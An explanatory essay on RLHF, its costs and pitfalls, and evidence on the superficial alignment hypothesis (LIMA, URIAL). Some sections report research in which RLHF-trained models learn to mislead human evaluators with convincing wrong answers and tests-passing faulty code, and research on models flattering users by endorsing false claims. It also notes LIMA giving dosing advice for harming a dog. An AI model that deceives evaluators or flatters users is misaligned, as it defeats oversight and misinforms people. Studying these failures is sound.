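# Aligning language models with little human feedback by using what pretraining has already taught them

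## How human feedback trains a language model

Aligning a language model means making it behave as people intend, which is to help with the task, be honest and avoid harm. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses that the model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the second model scores highly. This takes a great many human judgements. More and more researchers are trying to use few or none, arguing that a model trained on a large part of the internet has already learned what people mean by a helpful, true or harmful answer. Whether they are right depends on what the human judgements contribute.

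### What a pretrained model does with a question

A pretrained model, or base model, has learned one task, predicting text. During pretraining it processes passages from a huge collection, mostly web pages, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After pretraining, a user can supply the start of a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it token by token.

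A pretrained language model continues a question as it would any other text. Fortune (2022) gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which might well respond to a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more requests of the same kind. Such a prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises on a web page, so this continuation is a reasonable prediction even though it is useless as an answer. It doesn't show whether GPT-3 could explain the moon landing.

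*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as selecting the behaviour people want from everything the base model has learned. A coding assistant has to recognise common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but it should write code like the best programmers in its training data, who may be rare there. It should also know that half the population holds some misconception without asserting that misconception half the time. This selection happens in post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves.

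### Demonstrations

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the best-known account of the full procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, then had them write good responses to prompts. The training set for this stage held about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors wrote themselves. OpenAI's customers had submitted the rest.

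Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, using the same next-token objective as pretraining but far fewer texts. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that developers wrap each conversation in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They usually count prediction errors only on the assistant's part, so the model learns how to respond rather than how to ask. It also learns to stop by producing the marker that ends its turn. Lambert says that as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can work in a single domain, that about a million prompts make an excellent general starting point for RLHF, and that other language models now write most of the responses.

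### Comparisons

People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so in the next stage they only choose between responses. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, with a label for the better response. Lambert's example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The first response cites Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The second mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics. The labeller picks the first response.

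The label only ranks one response against the other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be correct or both wrong, and the pair can still be useful for training. He also stresses that the responses should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and a label helps most when it concerns text the model would produce. Preference data therefore goes out of date as the model changes. A team that trains in several rounds buys new comparisons for each, and even a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

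Ouyang and colleagues saved some labour by having contractors rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts. Any two contractors agreed on the better response about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and it probably is, but it also means that the label depended on who was judging in more than a quarter of comparisons.

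### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model. They replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, with one that turns the state at the end of the response into a score. The reward model therefore starts with what the network learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, and only has to learn from the comparisons which of those things to score highly.

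Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), we get

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

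Suppose a reward model scores the Rayleigh answer at 2.5 and the vague one at 1.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the Rayleigh answer will be preferred about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

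Training then raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response 1 point below, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly move the weights most.

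To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their own training set with 72% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 70%, which is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. Such a reward model works roughly like one more contractor, at almost no cost per judgement. RLHF is therefore already a way to get more training feedback from a limited number of human labels.

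### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

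The score is not the only thing that counts, however. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses the model now writes, or how much more probable those responses have become. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift.

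The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. If it overrates long answers with confident openings, training without the penalty will produce a language model that writes little else. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, preventing collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

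It also gives the problem an exact solution. The best policy under the objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, the good one scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of the good answer rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the bad answer practically disappears. But a response that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its score.

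In theory, RLHF only reweights responses the starting model could already write. I would not rely too heavily on this, because a language model gives nearly every string of words some tiny probability. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in two is technically reweighting, but it greatly changes what the model is likely to write.

Practice has also changed since 2022. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. One reason is that much of today's reinforcement learning takes its reward from a program that checks the answer, and such rewards are much harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. The original case for the penalty still applies when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

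Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to shorten the procedure. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), scores a response as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO takes less computing and engineering but needs the same kind of human labels.

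### Three ways for knowledge to be "already in" a model

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, suggested that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. But training with so little compute and data can still teach a model some new things. The suggestion also leaves open what it means for a model to already have a capability. Researchers use the idea in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

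Prompting changes nothing inside the model, so any knowledge a good prompt brings out must already have been there. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a user's request that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time without this added text, and 71% of the time with the best text the researchers found. The prompt therefore achieved some of what feedback training did, but not a large part of it, though a longer search might have found a better prompt.

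A model's knowledge may also be readable from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The pattern by which activations encode a concept is called a representation. To look for a representation of truth, a researcher can record the activations for many true and false statements and fit a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on new statements, the activations contain the information even if the model's own answers are wrong, though the model may not use it when it writes. Ouyang and colleagues noted that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief". They regarded the model as a black box, so they measured only whether its statements were true.

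Finally, a few training examples may bring the knowledge out. This does change the weights, but the argument is that if the resulting skill is much broader than the examples, most of it must have come from pretraining. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about code, which was very rare in the data too. The examples can hardly have taught it those languages, though they may well have taught it to treat a request as something to carry out. This sense of elicitation underlies the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the claim that alignment training mostly teaches a style of response. It is also the hardest to define, because there is no sharp line between getting a model to use what it has and teaching it something new.

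### Where the missing judgement might come from

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, place the sources of preference labels on a spectrum, with human annotators at one end and large language models at the other. Some proposals for reducing human feedback move along that spectrum, and others do without preference labels altogether. The main views are these:

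- A few examples are enough, because pretraining has supplied nearly all the knowledge and a small set of careful demonstrations can settle how the model should answer.
- A model can label its own training data, if the training procedure searches for labels that fit together in the light of what the model has already learned.
- Developers can set preferences by editing representations, which means finding the internal pattern for a concept such as honesty and strengthening it directly.
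- A model can multiply a little human input, so that a short list of written principles or a small batch of labels grows into a full set of AI feedback.
- Values are best taught through documents and reasons, with texts that explain why a model should behave in a certain way and not only examples of the behaviour.
- Human feedback supplies something that pretraining lacks, and methods that leave it out will either fall short or depend on human judgement that entered at some earlier stage.

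## What human feedback costs and where it misleads

Some researchers want to train with less human feedback because it is expensive and because people's judgements contain errors that training can magnify. The price of the labels is the most visible expense, but not the only one.

### Labels

The rankings for InstructGPT (2022) contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each ranking covered, but those pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data and predicted new comparisons badly.

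A year later, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that Meta had collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the model of that name. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was. The average example had about four turns of conversation and 800 tokens, which made it roughly three times as long as those in Anthropic's released helpfulness data. Meta's annotators also produced 27,540 demonstrations. The team stopped there and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, which was a reason to put more effort into comparisons. The reward models were still improving with each new batch of comparisons, so the results showed no obvious point at which to stop collecting them.

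Expert time costs more. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that the 600 training examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost about $60,000 to produce, against $360 for the computing. These examples are problems with checkable answers, not comparisons. Zhu and Kang assumed the price of $100 per example, but even at a tenth of that, the data would have cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

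### Instructions, checking and repeat orders

Before labelling starts, the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, costing about $500,000, as weekly deliveries over six weeks. The early batches mostly help the buyer work out what it wants, and the team expects to throw much of them away. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training pipeline isn't ready by then still has to accept the data, because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model.

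Training labelers and checking their work takes more time. Ouyang and colleagues trained their contractors for the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, quotes Meta as saying that content managers reviewed Llama 2 annotations by hand, though apparently only the demonstrations. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs whose two responses were too similar, so it paid for some labels it didn't use.

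The work then has to be repeated for each new version of the model. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions with RLHF and gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta went through six rounds for the next generation and collected new comparisons in each. Preference data collected for one model is also hard to reuse for another. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to do this on a small contract and failed.

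### Computing

Reinforcement learning with PPO uses at least four models at once: the model in training, the frozen copy used to compute the drift penalty, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates how much reward a response will earn. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, found that this takes more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated that a Llama model with 7 billion weights would need 220 gigabytes, while each of their processors had 80. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model reduced this to 68 gigabytes.

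Memory limits who can run RLHF, but early projects needed little computation compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on supervised fine-tuning and 60 on reinforcement learning, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) Post-training's share of total compute has since grown, and Lambert says it can reach 40% or more for reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. Much of that growth, however, comes from training on checkable answers, which has little to do with human preferences.

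### From one comparison to the whole bill

In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert estimates the full cost of post-training at about $10–20 million for Llama 2 (2023) and over $50 million for Llama 3.1 (2024). He made these estimates from outside Meta and based them mainly on headcount and data, with computing on top. He also estimates that a human comparison costs $5–20 and a label from a model less than a cent.

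At those prices, Llama 2's 1.42 million comparisons would have cost between $7.1 million and $28.4 million. At the top of that range, the labels alone would exceed Lambert's total. In 2024, he had also put Meta's likely spending on preference data alone at "$10-20 million plus". By his figures, labels could have made up anywhere from about a third of the Llama 2 bill to nearly all of it.

The gap is clearer for Llama 3.1, which used a similar amount of preference data. At $10 each, 1.42 million comparisons cost about $14 million. Lambert counts about 200 people on the post-training team. If, for illustration, each cost $250,000 a year and spent six months on the model, they would add $25 million. That would leave at least $11 million of his total for demonstrations, discarded batches, model-written data and computing. A $50 million total works out to about $35 per comparison, of which the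 label itself accounts for $10.

A method that needs no human labels removes only part of the cost of aligning a model. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3, a project at the Allen Institute for AI that bought no human data, still cost more than $1 million. The time saved may matter as much as the money, because the team doesn't have to wait for labels or buy them again when the model changes.

Data companies' revenue is an even rougher guide to the cost of preference labels. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion for 2025. They found that several such firms' combined revenue for 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of six leading models. But the revenue covers everything the firms sold, including written answers and difficult problems, while the computing figure covers only final training runs, not experiments or hardware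 purchases. Evaluation is a separate business. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena, which runs a public site for comparing models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026 after it began selling tests to companies.

### Disagreement

The 73% agreement rate among the InstructGPT contractors gives a rough idea of how often each of them was wrong. If each comparison has a right answer and people make mistakes independently, two people who are each right 84% of the time will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A majority vote of three such people would be right about 93% of the time, for three times the price. Because of the cost, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once, so their data mostly doesn't show which labels were in dispute.

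Disagreement is most common when the two responses are close in quality. The Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had rated one response significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for the final model, so this noise is less damaging than one might expect from the average accuracy of 63%.

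Some disagreement between contractors reflects different preferences rather than error. Most of the InstructGPT contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that the average preference may be the wrong target for a text that mainly affects a minority group. Screening contractors doesn't guarantee that they will agree, either. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, more often than the screened group.

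Voting also doesn't correct errors that labellers share, some of which their instructions can cause. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

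### Mistakes that people miss

A model may also learn to produce mistakes that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A person then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and a person, who could write and run tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers independently checked the answers about passages against those of people with no time limit, and the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem.

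They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the passages, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

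The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
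| Passages: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there comes from more convincing errors. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

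Through RLHF, the models had learned to produce wrong answers with fewer visible faults. Before RLHF, a bad argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. The programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. For one problem, a wrong program written after RLHF passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. A wrong program written before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

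Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had made less effort, and found that they spent as much time as before or slightly more. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers improved, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The team also tested a classifier that uses a model's activations to detect flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model in this study.

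The experiment was limited by its small models and by evaluators who were short of time. The programming reward also contained no human labels, so only the two passage results come from training on real human judgements. Those two are still troubling because Chatbot Arena votes are a widely accepted source of preference data.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes when the user is wrong. A common explanation is that labellers like agreement and reward models learn this preference from them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested whether labellers like agreement. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

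People preferred more agreeable responses, but only weakly. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Excluding pairs where both responses were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

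Much of that agreement was deserved, since people also preferred agreement when the user had the facts right. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people generally reward flattery.

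A weak preference in the labels can still have a strong effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, endorsements of a false claim become more common exactly when exp(r/β) is larger, on average, for the starting model's endorsements than for its corrections. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

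Suppose a model endorses a false claim 20% of the time, and labellers prefer the endorsement to the correction 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.36. If nothing else affects the score, RLHF with β at 0.5 raises the rate of endorsement from 20% to 34%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 90%. But if the model starts by endorsing the claim only 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to about 3.5%, even with β at 0.1. What the model learned in pretraining thus affects how much damage a biased reward can do. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested.

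Replacing the human judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against scoring rules that a language model had written around values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy. Models trained on rules that stressed a value agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rules that played it down. Even without training, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

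### Better annotators and better tools

Defenders of human feedback can reply that these are faults of hurried or badly designed labelling, which developers can fix. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement, which supports this reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the trained model as little as possible. Lambert adds that biases towards long answers or particular formatting are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

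*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues the opposite, that more preference data can never remove sycophancy. According to the paper, asking which response is better reduces many considerations to one choice, and agreement with the user is a surface feature that still influences that choice. The difference between datasets counts against the strong form of this argument, because the same kind of question produced very different preferences in different settings. But it doesn't refute the argument, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the labels and did not compare models trained on each dataset.

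Missed mistakes look harder to fix. Wen and colleagues list several aids for evaluators, including written critiques from another model, automatically generated tests, and debates between models, but note that few researchers have tested these on subtle, misleading errors. More time for labellers may not be enough. The reward model in the first row of the table was based on judgements from people who had no time limit, and it led to the largest rise in evaluators' errors.

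Better labelling also costs more. If each comparison cost $100, the price Zhu and Kang assume for expert work, Llama 2's comparisons would have cost about $142 million. A developer who wanted expert judgement would therefore have to buy far fewer labels or choose more carefully which pairs people see.

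## The view that a few examples are enough

Developers could use far less human feedback if pretraining already supplies nearly everything that alignment training seems to add. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is one part of the range of text the model can already produce, such as patient explanations rather than jokes or insults. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if keeping to that part is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

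### A thousand careful answers

To test this, Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts and responses. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept every response in the style of a helpful assistant.

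LIMA used no comparisons bought for the project, but its examples already reflected a good deal of human preference. The researchers took only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if its score from readers' votes was at least 10. Moderators had already weeded out poor articles on wikiHow. The researchers also had to use their own judgment to choose which stage of the training run to keep, because prediction error on new text didn't track the quality of the responses.

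Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated its response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. That comparison isolates the effect of the fine-tuning better than the one with DaVinci003, which started from a different pretrained model. LIMA's result against DaVinci003 therefore doesn't show what RLHF contributed.

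Smaller experiments suggested that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When ChatGPT graded the responses of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a six-point scale, training on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data brought no improvement, while filtering the data for quality added about half a point. The most persuasive result came from adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training set, which had contained none. In ten test conversations, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns before the addition and 1 of 46 after it. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to follow a conversation, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

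LIMA was weaker on safety. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples showed the assistant partly or fully refusing a request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when that intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something undetectable into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines. Zhou and colleagues also concede that writing such examples takes great mental effort, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer.

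### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model, such as Llama 2's chat version, answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

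The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and the beginnings of apologies. Words that carried the facts of an answer were usually the top choice in both models. The models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mainly teaches the language of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

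However, the method favours that conclusion. At every position, the base model was continuing text written by the tuned model, including an opening that had already established what kind of text it was. Counting tokens also gives every token equal weight, though a single token can decide whether an answer is right.

If the difference is mostly one of manner, a prompt might be enough to produce it. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every request. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. The answers respond in a friendly way, list numbered points and end with a short summary. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

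URIAL changes no weights and needs no new feedback, but the style its prompt gives a base model still depends on feedback that OpenAI had already paid people to provide. Lin and colleagues imitated ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they suspect that those models make so many lists because human feedback had rewarded lists.

For the evaluation, GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The average scores, out of 5, were:

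| Pretrained model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training. They write that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and work as interactive agents.

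### How far prompting goes

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models and on a more widely used benchmark, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Averaged over both turns, the developers' tuned versions of all nine pretrained models scored higher than the same models with URIAL. On the first turn alone, URIAL scored higher for two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

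The gap between URIAL and tuning was larger for newer models. With Llama 2 70B, URIAL scored 7.11 and the tuned version 7.20. With Llama 3 70B, the scores were 6.40 and 8.74, and with the base version of GPT-4 they were 6.50 and 8.99. Better pretraining evidently did not make the prompt a better substitute for tuning.

Part of the gap arises because URIAL's examples each contain only one question and one answer. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn than on the first. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

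Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from settings separate from the examples. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens. URIAL set it to zero, so that the model always picked the most likely token, and added a penalty on repetition. With those settings and no examples, one Mistral model scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This makes URIAL less impressive, but it strengthens the case that the base model could already answer questions. Fine-tuned models scored about the same at every setting tested, so one effect of tuning is to make good behaviour reliable under ordinary sampling.

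The examples still matter. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn with six good examples. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer down by one, so that every question was followed by the answer to a different question, the score fell to 2.13. When they kept the answers but left out the questions, it was 6.98. A model can apparently learn most of the style of answering from answers alone, but it also copies mismatches between questions and answers.

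Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score levelled off after about 30 examples, though its prompt can hold more than 200. Searching for the most useful additions to URIAL's three examples produced a score of 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27.

Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. On the first turn, the Mistral model did equally well with either method up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting when given 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though all the examples had only one turn. Adding more examples to the prompt pushed the second-turn score below that of the base model.

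These results are stronger evidence against prompting than against small training sets. Fine-tuning the Mistral model on at most 4,000 demonstrations, with no preference labels, brought it close to its official tuned version. However, Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction following, not safety.

### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that research like LIMA mostly evaluated a chatbot's style. They chose tasks whose answers can be right or wrong: school mathematics, coding, following instructions with checkable conditions, and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier if a dataset ran out.

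Accuracy kept rising, and it closely followed a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. That gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. (The law can't hold indefinitely, since this curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.)

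The gain depends heavily on the task. For coding with the same model, b is 23.43, so ten times the data improves accuracy by only about 10%. For checkable instructions, the improvement is 12% or 21%, depending on the training set. The objection is therefore strongest for mathematics and multihop questions, and weaker for following instructions, which is closer to what LIMA tested.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

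They then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, while the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's response 84.4% of the time and the other's 0.24% of the time. Such judgements aren't always misleading, since GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model on multihop questions, by 57% to 20%. The mathematics result still weakens the evidence for LIMA, which rests on similar overall judgements by people and GPT-4.

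A last experiment tested whether training after pretraining can add knowledge. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. The base model correctly answered 8% of direct questions about the events, and 65% after fine-tuning on them. A copy that was first trained on multihop questions containing no newer facts, and then fine-tuned on the events, reached 81%. On questions that combined a new fact with another one, this copy scored 55%, while the model without the multihop training scored 37%.

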